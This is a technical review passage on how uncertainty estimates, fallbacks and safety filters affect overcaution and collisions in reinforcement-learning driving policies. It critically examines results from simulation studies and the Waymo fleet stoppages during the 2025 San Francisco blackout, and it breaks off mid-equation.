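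To use uncertainty as a measure of danger, engineers have to compare it with actual outcomes. Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for simulated vehicles in *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*. They used *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of a single network, and measured how much the output varied over five passes. Among the most uncertain tenth of vehicles, 14.96% collided, left the road or didn't finish, compared with 1.01% of the least uncertain tenth.

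The measure clearly identified harder situations, but about 85% of the most uncertain vehicles completed their drives without any of these failures. A rule that stopped all the most uncertain vehicles would therefore mostly have stopped ones that were going to succeed.

Marvi and colleagues also report an *expected calibration error* of 0.014. This common measure (*Epistemic Deep Learning*, 2025) groups predictions by their stated probability and averages the gap between predicted and actual failure rates, so 0.014 means an average gap of 1.4 percentage points. They obtained this result only after fitting a curve that converts uncertainty into a probability of failure, and other traffic might need a different curve. A low error also doesn't show that the predictions can identify difficult situations, because giving every vehicle the average failure rate would produce no calibration error.

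The experiment also doesn't establish that too little data caused the uncertainty. Osband and colleagues prove that the spread produced by dropout doesn't change when engineers duplicate the training data, so engineers can't use it to tell whether a situation appeared in the data once or a thousand times.

Li and colleagues tested their ensemble on an unfamiliar scene, a left turn blocked by three crashed vehicles. Total uncertainty rose sharply at two narrow points along the route and fell after the car passed the first. Each time it rose, another vehicle was also moving into the car's path. Since total uncertainty includes aleatoric uncertainty, the rise could have come from the moving traffic as well as from the unfamiliar wreck.

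Distributional critics also need checking. *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (Prasad, 2026) examined them in small Atari-style games. Where a critic predicted a trade-off in risk between the two best actions, Prasad restarted the game from that moment 2,000 times for each action. The results contradicted between 40% and 95% of the strongest predictions, depending on the game and the algorithm. Ensembles and recalibration didn't solve the problem.

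The critics did much better in a control game with real gambles whose size they could observe. There, the restarts confirmed at least 96% of the real trade-offs. Intersections also involve real risks, so driving critics may do better than those in the Atari-style games, but they can't observe other drivers' intentions the way the control-game critics could observe the size of the gambles.

Engineers could run the same check in a driving simulator, as long as every restart uses new random numbers. In Prasad's first attempt, copying the game also copied its random number generator, so every replay played out the same way. This made all the predicted risks look false.

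## What happens when an unsure car falls back on a cautious action?

The simplest way to use a policy's confidence is to set a threshold below which the car gives way or stops. This can prevent crashes in unfamiliar traffic. But it does little to help a policy that already waits too much, and if every car in a fleet becomes unsure at once, many can stop together.

### The threshold rule

In their 2020 intersection study, Hoel and colleagues trained ten critics and measured disagreement with the coefficient of variation, *c*ᵥ. After training, the policy chooses its action as follows:

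$$\max_{a}\ \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}Q_k(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad c_v(s,a)<0.2$$

The car discards every action whose uncertainty is 0.2 or more, then takes the remaining action with the highest average value. If no action remains, it falls back on giving way.

Suppose the critics' average estimate of the value of "take way" is 0.80, with an uncertainty of 0.30. Their estimate for following the first crossing car is 0.70, with an uncertainty of 0.10, and for "give way" it is 0.60, with an uncertainty of 0.05. The rule discards "take way" as too uncertain, so the car follows the first crossing car. The car uses the fallback only if every available action is too uncertain.

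The fallback is harsher than the ordinary "give way" action. It has no limit on jerk, and it can brake at up to 10 metres per second squared, about as hard as a car can brake on a dry road, instead of 5. A car travelling at 10 metres per second can therefore stop in 5 metres instead of 10. No vehicle followed the car in the simulation, so a sudden stop couldn't cause a rear-end collision.

Hoel and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.2 based on familiar traffic, where the uncertainty of the chosen action averaged about 0.04 and was below 0.15 in 99% of decisions. The fallback should therefore rarely interfere in such traffic. But the policy makes four decisions a second, so even rare interruptions can affect many drives. If 0.5% of decisions exceeded the threshold independently of one another, 18% of ten-second drives would contain at least one such decision. Uncertain decisions probably come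 in clusters, which would make the true share smaller.

### Fewer collisions, unknown delay

The training traffic consisted of one to four other vehicles with desired speeds of 8 to 12 metres a second. A quarter of them stopped at the intersection, and the rest drove through regardless of what the car did.

In 100 test episodes with traffic similar to that in training, the trained policy still had occasional collisions, and the threshold rule removed all of them. In one, the policy had braked too late to avoid the other vehicle. Its uncertainty had risen sharply beforehand, and with the rule in place the car braked in time. Hoel and colleagues explain that even familiar traffic contains rare events on which the critics have had little training. Zero collisions in 100 episodes is still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%.

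They then gave all the other vehicles the same speed and tested speeds from 10 to 20 metres a second. The rule prevented most of the collisions that occurred without it. As speeds rose, the car used the fallback at least once in a larger share of episodes.

A vehicle 40 metres away arrives in 3.3 seconds at 12 metres per second, the fastest speed in training, but in 2 seconds at 20 metres per second. In one episode at the higher speed, the policy predicted that the car would cross first, and following it would have caused a crash. With the fallback rule, the car braked because the uncertainty of every action passed the threshold as the car approached the last point where it could still stop.

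The paper reports collisions and how often the car used the fallback. It also reports the average return and the share of episodes in which the car reached its goal, both during training. It doesn't report crossing times, waiting times or timeouts with the rule switched on. Episodes ended after 20 seconds, so a car that gave way the whole time would count as collision-free. When the car fell back more often at high speed, it could have stopped briefly and then crossed, or it might never have crossed.

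### Why the rule can't cure an overcautious policy

Suppose an overcautious policy values waiting at 0.8 and going at 0.5, but the true value of going is 0.9. If the critics' estimates agree for both actions, both pass the test and the car waits because waiting has the higher estimate. If their estimates for going disagree, the rule discards going and the car still waits.

The rule could make the car go only if waiting were too uncertain and going were not. A policy that has mostly waited is unlikely to meet that condition, because most of its data are about waiting. Hoel and colleagues also observed that the actions the policy didn't choose were often more uncertain than the one it chose.

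Disagreement among the ten critics leads the car to explore during training, but holds it back afterwards. At the start of each training episode, the algorithm picks one critic at random and uses it to choose every action. If that critic overrates an unfamiliar crossing, the car tries it, and about half the critics store the result.

A fallback can save time if it replaces caution that engineers would otherwise apply everywhere. Suppose a wide safety margin adds 5 seconds to every crossing, and an engineer replaces it with a fallback that delays the car by 15 seconds each time. If the car uses the fallback in 10% of crossings, the average delay drops to 1.5 seconds. If the car moves to an unfamiliar district and uses the fallback in half its crossings, the average is 7.5 seconds, which is worse than the fixed margin. The two designs cause equal delay when the car falls back in a third of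 its crossings.

### Choosing among degrees of caution

A single threshold of 0.2 treats an uncertainty of 0.19 as acceptable and 0.21 as unacceptable. The planner in *Dynamically Conservative Self-Driving Planner for Long-Tail Cases* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2023) compares several manoeuvres and chooses the one with the best worst-case estimate, instead of using a threshold. Long-tail cases are rare and dangerous situations for which the planner has little or no training data.

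The planner makes a decision ten times a second:

1. It generates ten candidate manoeuvres. Nine have different target speeds and sideways positions, and the tenth brakes to a stop as soon as possible.
2. Several neural networks predict how the surrounding vehicles will move. Each network has learned from a different sample of the driving data.
3. The planner simulates every manoeuvre under each network's predictions and calculates its average reward.
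4. It gives each manoeuvre the lowest of these averages as its score, then picks the manoeuvre with the highest score.

If *T*ₖ is prediction network number *k*, and *Q*(*s*,π,*T*ₖ) is the estimated value of manoeuvre π under that network, the choice is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{k}\ Q(s,\pi,T_k)$$

Suppose the car uses five networks and the penalty for a collision is 500 points, as it is in the paper. Braking scores −20 under every network because it wastes time. In a familiar situation, going scores about −5 under all five, so the car goes. In an unfamiliar one, four networks still give −5, but the fifth predicts a 10% chance of a collision and gives −55. This planner brakes because it uses the worst estimate for going, −55, which is lower than the −20 for braking. A planner that used the average, −15, would go.

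Wide disagreement doesn't always make the planner stop. In the earlier example, five critics disagreed widely but all preferred going to waiting. Their worst estimates were 0.2 for going and 0.1 for waiting, so this planner would go, whereas a threshold rule would not. The planner can also slow down or move sideways when a threshold rule might make the car stop.

Zhou and colleagues tested the planner on a left turn across traffic in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They created 300 cases with different starting positions, speeds and intentions for the other vehicles, and tested the planner 50 times on each. The planner had plenty of training data for some cases and none for others.

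The comparison included an efficient planner, which always picks the manoeuvre with the highest expected reward, and a cautious one, which avoids every position that another vehicle could reach. The dynamic planner in the table uses five prediction networks.

| Planner | Safety rate | Average speed, all cases | Average speed, long-tail cases | Average speed, typical cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | 96.57% | 4.95 m/s | 4.56 m/s | 5.25 m/s |
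| Cautious | 100% | 1.02 m/s | 0.80 m/s | 2.85 m/s |
| Dynamic | 100% | 3.95 m/s | 1.57 m/s | 4.95 m/s |

The dynamic planner matched the cautious planner's safety rate and drove almost four times as fast. It was 20% slower than the efficient planner overall, but only 6% slower in typical cases. Using a cautious fallback can therefore be much faster than driving cautiously everywhere.

The speeds for the two types of case may not be directly comparable between planners. The overall speeds imply that typical cases made up 57% of the total for the efficient planner, 11% for the cautious one and 70% for the dynamic one. These shares should be equal if all three planners faced the same mix. Zhou and colleagues divided the cases by estimated confidence, so the division may have differed between planners.

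The paper also doesn't report how often the car got stuck. It calls its safety measure a non-collision rate, but the formula counts drives that the car finished safely, so it is unclear how a car that stood still would score. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that worst-case planning can leave the car deadlocked, unable to move. They argue that this caution is necessary in long-tail cases, and that the car can set off again once its confidence improves.

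Adding more prediction networks made the car slower:

| Prediction networks | Safety rate | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.2% | 4.57 m/s |
| 5 | 100% | 3.95 m/s |
| 10 | 100% | 3.40 m/s |
| 15 | 100% | 3.21 m/s |
| 20 | 100% | 3.19 m/s |

Adding a network to the set can only lower a manoeuvre's worst estimate or leave it unchanged. Going from five networks to twenty cut the average speed by 19% with no measured gain in safety. The extra networks might prevent collisions too rare to appear in these tests, but adding them as a precaution could also make the car overcautious.

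### Falling back on a planner that keeps driving

A fallback can keep the car moving. In their other 2023 paper, which used the voting method described earlier, Zhou and colleagues switch to a conventional planner when the learned policy is unreliable. This planner generates several trajectories, removes those that it predicts would cause a collision, and picks the best of the rest for comfort and progress. It brakes to a stop only if every trajectory fails the collision check.

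The learned policy takes over when its action has a higher average estimate than the conventional planner's and enough critics score it higher. Both actions must also have been trained a minimum amount in similar situations. This could help if the conventional planner is overcautious, because the car can use the learned policy's bolder action when there is good evidence for it.

Zhou and colleagues tested the system on left turns at a simulated T-junction, with 1,000 attempts for each stage of training. Its success rate rose from 67.2% to 94.8% as the policy gained experience, and it performed better than the conventional planner throughout. Requiring more critics to agree made the car use the learned policy less, which brought its performance closer to the conventional planner's.

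Unlike the 2020 study, this test counts a stuck car as a failure. However, the paper combines stuck cars and collisions into one rate, so we can't tell how much the system reduced each. The time limit is also strict. The paper gives five seconds at a standstill as an example of being stuck, and a sensible driver may wait longer than that for a gap. In training, a collision and a stuck car both earned a reward of 0, which gave the policy little incentive to wait rather than crash.

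### When a whole fleet is unsure at once

Robotaxis can also fall back on people. Philip Koopman, a professor emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that companies generally program their robotaxis to stop and request remote help when the cars are unsure. This went wrong in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, when nearly a third of the city lost power and many traffic lights went dark.

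The outage was not a published safe-RL experiment. In its accounts, Waymo doesn't explain whether it used reinforcement learning to train its driving policy or how a car determines that it is unsure. There is also no comparison with the same cars driving through the blackout without asking for help.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. A car that asks waits until someone answers, according to Waymo's filing to state regulators (2026). In the first hours of a power outage, the cars had no notable problems with dark signals. At about 5 p.m., requests began to far exceed their usual volume, answers slowed, and some cars remained at intersections. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

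In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a statement published three days after the outage began, Waymo acknowledges that the requests created a backlog and that the resulting delays contributed to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. It also reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area, and the fleet made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. The company notes that traffic and other drivers' behaviour caused some of them. Even if every stop had happened at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one for every four successful crossings.

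A fallback that normally works can fail when many cars in a fleet need it at once. Suppose 800 cars each ask for help once every 100 minutes. That makes 8 requests a minute, so a remote team that can answer 10 a minute keeps up. If a blackout makes each moving car ask twice as often, requests start at 16 a minute. After half an hour, about 135 cars are waiting, and a new request takes more than 13 minutes to reach the front of the queue. These numbers are invented, but any remote team has a limit, and cars with the same software are likely to become unsure in the same situations.

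A commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, pointed out that some stopped robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis. Workers may then need to move certain cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car's request separately.

Independent reports confirm that the cars obstructed traffic. Mijares Torres (2025) reported in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* that cars stopped mid-ride across the city. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026) identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a stationary Waymo blocked public transport. One transit vehicle lost 41 minutes, and a stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.

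The explanation for the stops is harder to check. SFMTA warns that the effects of the stranded cars can be hard to separate from those of the outage. The backlog explanation also comes from Waymo. Its representatives repeated it to state regulators in January, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported, and to the city in March. The city's records are consistent with an overloaded support system. They show that one emergency worker spent 53 minutes on Waymo's hotline for first responders, mostly on hold, but not how long the cars' own requests waited.

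Some evidence suggests the cars were overcautious. At the March hearing, Waymo's Chinmay Jain said the system's "cautious approach" to completely dark intersections had contributed to the problem, The Voice of San Francisco reported. More than 96% of the long stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo adds that it can't always tell whether a stopped car needed remote help. Some cars could probably have gone sooner, but driving on later doesn't prove there was a safe gap earlier.

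Koopman called the event an "operational management failure" and did not think the cars' software had failed. The distinction isn't clear-cut, because the software determined how often the cars asked for help and the company determined how many people were available to answer. The Voice of San Francisco reported that Waymo had about 70 remote workers, based in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines.

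Waymo made changes to both. By the end of January 2026, it had added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It could also mark an area as having a blackout, which reduces the number of requests. Information that the whole district has lost power should make a car less unsure about a dark signal, whereas raising a confidence threshold would let the car proceed with no new information.

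According to SFCTA, Waymo told the March hearing that it had also adjusted its driving system, trained hotline staff and introduced a way to prioritise urgent problems. The company declined to disclose the ratio of remote workers to cars, how long disabled cars had blocked traffic, or when it would increase its capacity to respond. Without the staffing ratio, outsiders can't estimate how large a blackout the remote team could handle before another backlog formed.

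## Can confidence change the safety constraint during training?

A run-time fallback can't change what the policy has learned, but engineers can also use confidence during training. *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) uses uncertainty estimates to block uncertain actions at run time, but suggests that using them to improve the learning process might be even more important.

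The paper also proposes a graded measure of confidence. If *c*ᵥ is the coefficient of variation, *c*ₘᵢₙ its minimum value and *c*ₛₐ𝒇ₑ the threshold for a safe action, then

$$\text{confidence}=1-\frac{c_v-c_{\min}}{c_{\text{safe}}-c_{\min}}$$

With a minimum of 0.02 and a threshold of 0.20, an uncertainty of 0.11 gives a confidence of 0.5. A graded measure could suit training because an algorithm could use it to tighten or loosen a constraint slightly instead of switching it on or off.

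### Lag-U's three uses of uncertainty

According to the abstract of *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving With Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation*, Lag-U uses an ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty in three places:

- During training, it encourages the car to explore.
- Also during training, it modifies the safety constraint, so that the policy learns to take account of risk.
- During deployment, it helps the car choose safer actions.

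According to its abstract, Lag-U outperformed other safe-RL methods and avoided an "ultra-conservative policy". The abstract contains no equations, driving scenarios, numbers or names of the competing methods. It also doesn't specify whether high uncertainty tightens or loosens the constraint. Simple formulas that are not taken from Lag-U can still show how the first two uses might conflict.

### Exploring a crossing, then avoiding it

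Suppose five critics' value estimates average 0.60 for crossing ahead of a horse-drawn cart, with a standard deviation of 0.24. Their estimates for waiting average 0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.02. To encourage exploration, the training algorithm adds the standard deviation to the average. Crossing then scores 0.84 and waiting 0.67, so the car crosses. In deployment, a safety rule subtracts the standard deviation instead. Crossing now scores 0.36 and waiting 0.63, so the car waits.

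These opposite choices make sense if training happens in a simulator, where a crash does no harm and every attempt gives data about carts. If the crossings go well, the average might rise to 0.80 and the standard deviation fall to 0.01. Crossing would then score 0.79 in deployment, and the car would cross. If many crossings end in crashes, the average falls and the car has good reason to wait. But if training ends before the car has met enough carts, the finished policy still avoids them.

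The conflict arises when uncertainty also tightens the constraint during training. Let σ be the critics' disagreement about an action. Suppose the algorithm adds σ to the estimated reward, to encourage exploration, and 0.05σ to the estimated cost, as a precaution. With a Lagrange multiplier λ, the action's score becomes

$$Q_r+\sigma-\lambda\,(Q_c+0.05\,\sigma)=Q_r-\lambda\,Q_c+(1-0.05\,\lambda)\,\sigma$$

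At λ = 10, the last term is +0.5σ, so uncertainty makes the action more attractive. The sign changes at λ = 20, and by λ = 50 the term is −1.5σ, so uncertainty counts against the action. If λ rises above 20, the car stops exploring unfamiliar crossings and learns no more about them.

One solution is to explore in some training episodes and apply the stricter constraint in others. The abstract doesn't explain how Lag-U balances the two.

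### Pessimism where the critic is unsure

In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2025) change the cost critic itself. Their Uncertain Safety Critic (USC) is an alternative to the *conservative safety critic*, which deliberately overestimates cost so that the policy doesn't miss a danger. They argue that this overestimation spreads across large regions and makes dangerous actions harder to distinguish from merely unfamiliar ones.

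The blurring matters because a policy with continuous actions, such as acceleration, learns from the *gradient* of the critic's estimate, which shows how the cost would change if the car accelerated slightly more. Suppose the true costs of pulling out gently, moderately and hard are 0.02, 0.04 and 0.30. Adding 0.20 to every estimate would leave the differences between them unchanged. But if pessimism raises the low estimates most, to 0.29, 0.30 and 0.31, the gradient is almost flat and gives the policy little reason to avoid pulling out hard.

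High cost estimates can make a car wait, though a flat gradient alone doesn't, since the reward still favours going. In Bethell and colleagues' training loop, the safety critic checks every proposed action against a cost tolerance. If the estimated cost exceeds the tolerance, the algorithm generates random variations of the action and picks the one with the lowest estimated cost. With a tolerance of 0.10, pulling out gently or moderately would pass under the true costs, but all three actions would fail under the inflated estimates.

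USC applies more pessimism where the critic is uncertain. It measures uncertainty with a single critic instead of an ensemble:

$$u(s,a)=g^{\top}\Bigl(\sum_i g_i\,g_i^{\top}+\delta I\Bigr)^{-1}g$$

Here *g* lists how much the critic's cost estimate for action *a* in state *s* would change if each of the critic's weights changed slightly. Each *g*ᵢ is the same kind of list for one example in the current training batch, and δ*I* is a small term that keeps the calculation stable. If the estimates for many of these examples depend on the same weights as the estimate for *a* in *s*, *u* is small.

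Suppose a batch contains 99 hatchbacks and one cart. Assume also that the cost estimate for each kind of vehicle depends on one weight of its own, and that every relevant gradient is 1. With δ = 1, the uncertainty is 1 ÷ (99 + 1) = 0.01 for a hatchback and 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.5 for the cart.

The algorithm then sets the strength of the pessimism to ln(1 + *u*), and doubles it if the predicted cost is above the batch average. Without doubling, the strength is 0.01 for the hatchback and 0.41 for the cart, or about 40 times as high for the cart. But the calculation covers only one batch, so a familiar vehicle that is rare in that batch can also look uncertain.

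Bethell and colleagues' formula for the pessimism term doesn't match their description of it. They intend the term to overestimate the cost of alternatives to the recorded action, but minimising the formula as printed would lower the estimates for those alternatives and raise the one for the recorded action. Their published code could show which version produced the results.

Extra pessimism could become permanent where data are scarce, so USC has a second step called refinement. It selects the most uncertain examples and moves their estimated costs toward those of nearby examples whose costs the critic predicts confidently. Closer neighbours count for more: if two neighbours at distances 1 and 3 have costs of 0 and 0.4, their weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the uncertain example's new target cost is 0.1. A penalty discourages large changes to the critic's predictions.

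This works if similar situations are about equally dangerous. But a cart's nearest neighbour might be a hatchback in the same position. The critic would then estimate a similar cost for the cart, and its uncertainty about carts could fall even though the car had not encountered any more of them.

### Checking the 83% and 40% figures

Bethell and colleagues tested USC on six simulated tasks. In CarGoal1 and CarGoal2, a car-like robot drives to a goal while avoiding 9 or 20 hazards. In CarButton1 and CarButton2, it has to press the correct button while avoiding hazards and wrong buttons. The other two tasks involve a robot arm that reaches for a target and a two-legged runner with a speed limit. None of the tasks resembles road traffic, since even those with the car-like robot have no lanes, right-of-way rules or human drivers.

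The paper's abstract reports that USC reduced gradient error by about 83%. This figure comes from CarGoal2 alone, where the error fell from 0.58 with an ordinary safety critic to 0.10 with USC. The conservative critic's error was 1.95, so USC's was 95% lower.

However, a more accurate gradient did not reliably produce a better policy. In the same task, the conservative critic had nearly 20 times USC's gradient error, but its reward during training was almost as high, at 8.65 compared with 8.84. Its average cost was 5.28, compared with 5.05 for USC. The ordinary critic had less than a third of the conservative critic's gradient error, but its reward was only 7.54.

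The abstract also reports about 40% fewer safety violations, but the comparison is with DDPG, a standard algorithm with no safety mechanism. Bethell and colleagues illustrate the reduction with CarButton1, where the average cost during training was 9.50 for DDPG and 6.02 for USC, which is 37% lower. The conservative critic's cost was lower still, at 5.57, and all three exceeded the limit of 5. So the 40% figure doesn't show that varying pessimism with uncertainty is safer than applying it everywhere.

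The tests after training are more relevant to overcaution because they also measure how often the robot finished its task. The table shows the results of ten runs of each method on the two button tasks.

| Method | CarButton1 success | CarButton1 cost | CarButton2 success | CarButton2 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 90% | 71.4 | 100% | 31.3 |
| PID Lagrangian | 0% | 0.0 | 0% | 0.0 |
| Ordinary safety critic | 50% | 0.0 | 0% | 0.0 |
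| Conservative safety critic | 70% | 7.9 | 80% | 14.1 |
| USC without refinement | 100% | 22.2 | 100% | 24.0 |
| USC | 100% | 15.9 | 100% | 13.6 |

The PID Lagrangian method, which Stooke and colleagues designed to damp swings in the multiplier, never finished either task and never incurred any cost. Its reward was close to zero, so the robot seems to have made almost no progress, which looks like severe overcaution. The ordinary safety critic had the same problem in CarButton2, although it isn't deliberately pessimistic. The conservative critic finished more often than the ordinary one in both tasks, so uniform pessimism can't be the main reason these robots failed to finish.

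USC finished every run, but its average cost was about three times the limit of 5. In CarButton1, its cost was also twice the conservative critic's, so it may have finished more often partly by driving less safely. In CarButton2, it did slightly better than the critic on both completion and cost. Ten runs are too few to establish a difference between completion rates of 70% or 80% and 100%, and the costs varied widely from run to run.

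The version without refinement also finished every run, which suggests that the uncertainty weighting was enough to keep the robot moving. But the comparison didn't include a conservative critic with uniformly weaker pessimism, so the improvement could come from less pessimism overall rather than from applying it where the critic is uncertain.

### Asking an expert for help

An algorithm can also use uncertainty to change the experience the car learns from. In *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, the car hands control to an expert when the car is uncertain during training. The expert is CARLA's Traffic Manager, a rule-based program with access to the state of every vehicle in the simulation. After training, the car has to drive without the expert.

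The car asks for help when its epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty exceeds a chosen percentile of its recent values. Li and colleagues criticise manually chosen thresholds because they often suit only particular scenarios. A percentile adapts as the policy's uncertainty changes, but it measures uncertainty only relative to the recent past. If the threshold is the 90th percentile, few new values exceed it while uncertainty is falling. Once uncertainty levels off, about one in ten will, even if the policy has become very reliable.

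In the best version, the expert drives for five steps, and the car must then drive for at least five steps before asking again. The expert is available for half of the training. The car stores the expert's driving and its own in the same memory and scores both with the same reward, so it can learn to outperform the expert. This method changes the training data, but it has no cost limit and therefore no safety constraint to adjust.

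The tests used three intersections that the car had not seen in training, all without traffic lights. Traffic density is the number of vehicles as a share of the simulated environment's maximum. The comparison policy, which had no expert, was an implicit quantile network, a standard distributional method.

| Expert advice during training | Success at density 0.75 | Success at density 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
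| None | 67.0% | 55.3% |
| One step at a time, half of training | 67.3% | 52.7% |
| Five steps at a time, half of training | 73.5% | 60.7% |
| Five steps at a time, three-quarters of training | 64.2% | 47.1% |

The reported gain of 5 to 7% is in percentage points, 6.5 in the lighter traffic and 5.4 in the denser traffic. Each version was trained three times, and the gains are about as large as the variation in the results.

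Asking for help at uncertain moments was not enough to improve the policy. With one step of advice at a time, the car did no better than without an expert. The paper explains that a single step doesn't show the car a whole manoeuvre. Too much advice hurt performance, since the car succeeded less often when the expert was available for three-quarters of training.

The experiments varied the length and amount of advice and the measure of epistemic uncertainty, but high uncertainty always triggered the advice. Giving the same amount of advice at random times would show whether the timing mattered. Without that comparison, the gain could come from watching a well-informed driver for five steps at a time.

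The results also don't show whether the car became less overcautious, because the paper combines collisions, leaving the road and timeouts into one failure rate. In a further test, the trained car slowed to a stop whenever its aleatoric uncertainty was unusually high, and its success rate at density 0.75 rose to 76%. If that small gain is real, the policy could have avoided some of its remaining failures by being more cautious.

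### Acting less randomly when unsure

Lag-U encourages exploration when uncertainty is high, whereas Uddin, Raza and colleagues (2026) reduce it in *Reliable Policy Transfer for Safety-Aware End-to-End Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their method builds on soft actor-critic, which rewards a policy for keeping its actions partly random so that it continues to explore. They reduce the weight on this randomness, or *entropy*, when uncertainty is high and restore it when uncertainty is low. The uncertainty measure combines how unclear the observations are, for example in fog, with how much several critics disagree.

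Less random driving isn't necessarily more cautious, although Uddin and colleagues describe the result that way. Reducing a policy's randomness can make its most likely action even more likely, whether or not that action is cautious. Suppose the policy goes at an unfamiliar crossing 70% of the time and waits 30% of the time. Reducing the randomness might make it go 95% of the time. If it had waited more often than it went, it would now wait almost every time, so an overcautious policy can become more overcautious.

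Their reward also includes a bonus for confident driving, weighted at 0.15, compared with 0.30 for progress. A car might earn part of this bonus by driving cautiously where it can see clearly, although it would lose the reward for progress. When Uddin and colleagues raised the weight on progress to 0.50, route completion rose by 2.1%, but collisions increased by 2 per 1,000 kilometres.

They trained the policy in CARLA at night, in heavy rain and fog. To test the effect of controlling randomness, they compared the full system with a version that kept the weight on entropy fixed. The full system had 6 collisions per 1,000 kilometres, and the fixed version had 8. Even if each version had driven 1,000 kilometres, chance could easily produce a difference of two collisions.

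The full system also did better on lane-keeping, stability and an overall driving score. The comparison doesn't include timeouts or waiting times, so it can't show whether reducing randomness made the car wait more or less.

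## Can a safety filter relax when the policy is confident?

Uncertainty can shape what a policy learns, but a strict filter can still overrule the trained policy at a stop line. Two systems from Tongji University make the filter respond to uncertainty. In simulation, both froze far less often than the fixed filters the same researchers tested, but neither study includes a comparison with a filter that is always looser.

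### Changing the policy and keeping the filter

An engineer can also reduce unnecessary waiting without loosening the filter. *Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving* (Kamran, Engelgeh et al., 2021) describes policies trained at simulated intersections, where obstacles hide some of the traffic, to trigger a strict filter less often. The filter allows an action only if the car could afterwards still stop before the crossing traffic or clear the intersection, even if a hidden vehicle were approaching at top speed. During training, an intervention ends the episode and gives the policy a 1-point penalty, equal in size to the reward for reaching its goal.

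The table compares three ways of driving with this filter, none of which led to a collision. The sensors were accurate, and 30% of other drivers were willing to yield. Interference measures how abruptly the filter changed the car's acceleration when it intervened.

| Driving method | Average crossing time | Interference |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the fastest approved action | 7.7 s | 83.6 |
| Distributional policy, fastest setting | 9.8 s | 25.0 |
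| Standard policy | 20.0 s | 10.8 |

The filter was equally strict in all three cases, so its strictness alone can't explain why the standard policy took more than twice as long as the others. That policy seems to have learned to hang back so that the filter would rarely intervene.

The distributional policy calculates CVaR over the worst fraction of outcomes, and an engineer can change this fraction after training. Kamran and colleagues tried ten values and reported the one that produced the fastest driving. They suggested that future policies could adjust the fraction automatically as uncertainty changes.

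### A vote between the policy and the filter

Yu and colleagues automated the adjustment in 2025, but applied it to the filter. Their system, USDC, adds to the barrier condition a term that grows with the policy's uncertainty, which makes the filter stricter. The critics then vote on whether the car carries out the policy's original action or the filtered one.

Each critic calculates the CVaR of both actions. If *p* is the percentile of the current uncertainty among recent values, written as a fraction, the car uses the policy's action only when

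$$\frac{\text{number of critics that rate the policy's action at least as highly}}{\text{total number of critics}}>p$$

Suppose there are five critics, and the policy proposes pulling out while the filter proposes waiting. At a familiar crossing, the uncertainty is at the 30th percentile, so *p* is 0.30. Three critics score pulling out higher than waiting. Their share, 0.60, exceeds *p*, so the car pulls out. At an unfamiliar crossing, *p* is 0.90. Even if four critics score pulling out higher, their share of 0.80 is below *p*, so the car waits.

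Yu and colleagues claim that under low uncertainty, this rule ensures the policy performs no worse than the filter. But at *p* = 0.30, two critics out of five are enough to let the car go, even if the other three rate waiting higher. The vote also favours the policy, because training has pushed the policy toward actions that these same critics rate highly. When the policy wins the vote, the car can carry out an action that fails the filter's safety condition.

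USDC's combined uncertainty value can also hide a rise in epistemic uncertainty. It is a weighted average of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, with more weight on whichever is unusually high compared with its own recent values. If aleatoric uncertainty is 3 and epistemic uncertainty is 0.5, and both are typical, each gets half the weight and the average is 1.75. If epistemic uncertainty then doubles to 1, its weight can rise to about 62%, but the average only reaches 1.76 because the extra weight goes to the smaller number. The car could therefore encounter something unfamiliar, such as a horse-drawn cart, with almost no change in its combined uncertainty.

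Despite these problems, USDC did well in the tests. The table gives averages over left turns, right turns and driving straight on.

| Version | Success | Frozen | Collisions | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 89.5% | 1.2% | 10.5% | 7.82 m/s |
| USDC | 93.2% | 4.7% | 3.7% | 7.77 m/s |
| Fixed filter | 73.3% | 27.8% | 2.8% | 6.79 m/s |

Over 600 test drives, USDC had 41 fewer collisions than the version without a filter, but 21 more frozen drives. Compared with the fixed filter, it had 139 fewer frozen drives and five more collisions, though the difference in collisions could easily be due to chance. All 200 of USDC's right turns succeeded, so its frozen drives all happened on left turns or when driving straight on.

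Yu and colleagues added the fixed filter to a policy already trained with USDC, so differences in training are unlikely to explain the gap. The vote probably explains most of it, because it is the part of USDC that can let the policy override the filter. But the vote might work just as well without an uncertainty estimate. The researchers could test this by fixing *p* at 0.5, so that a simple majority always decides. If the car then froze and collided no more often than with USDC, adjusting the vote to uncertainty would not have helped.

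### Adding slack to the barrier

In their 2026 extension, called RUDC, Li and colleagues dropped the vote. The car always carries out the filter's output, and the filter itself becomes looser when the policy is confident. An action passes if

$$\Delta h+\hat w+\delta(\sigma)+\lambda h\ \ge\ 0$$

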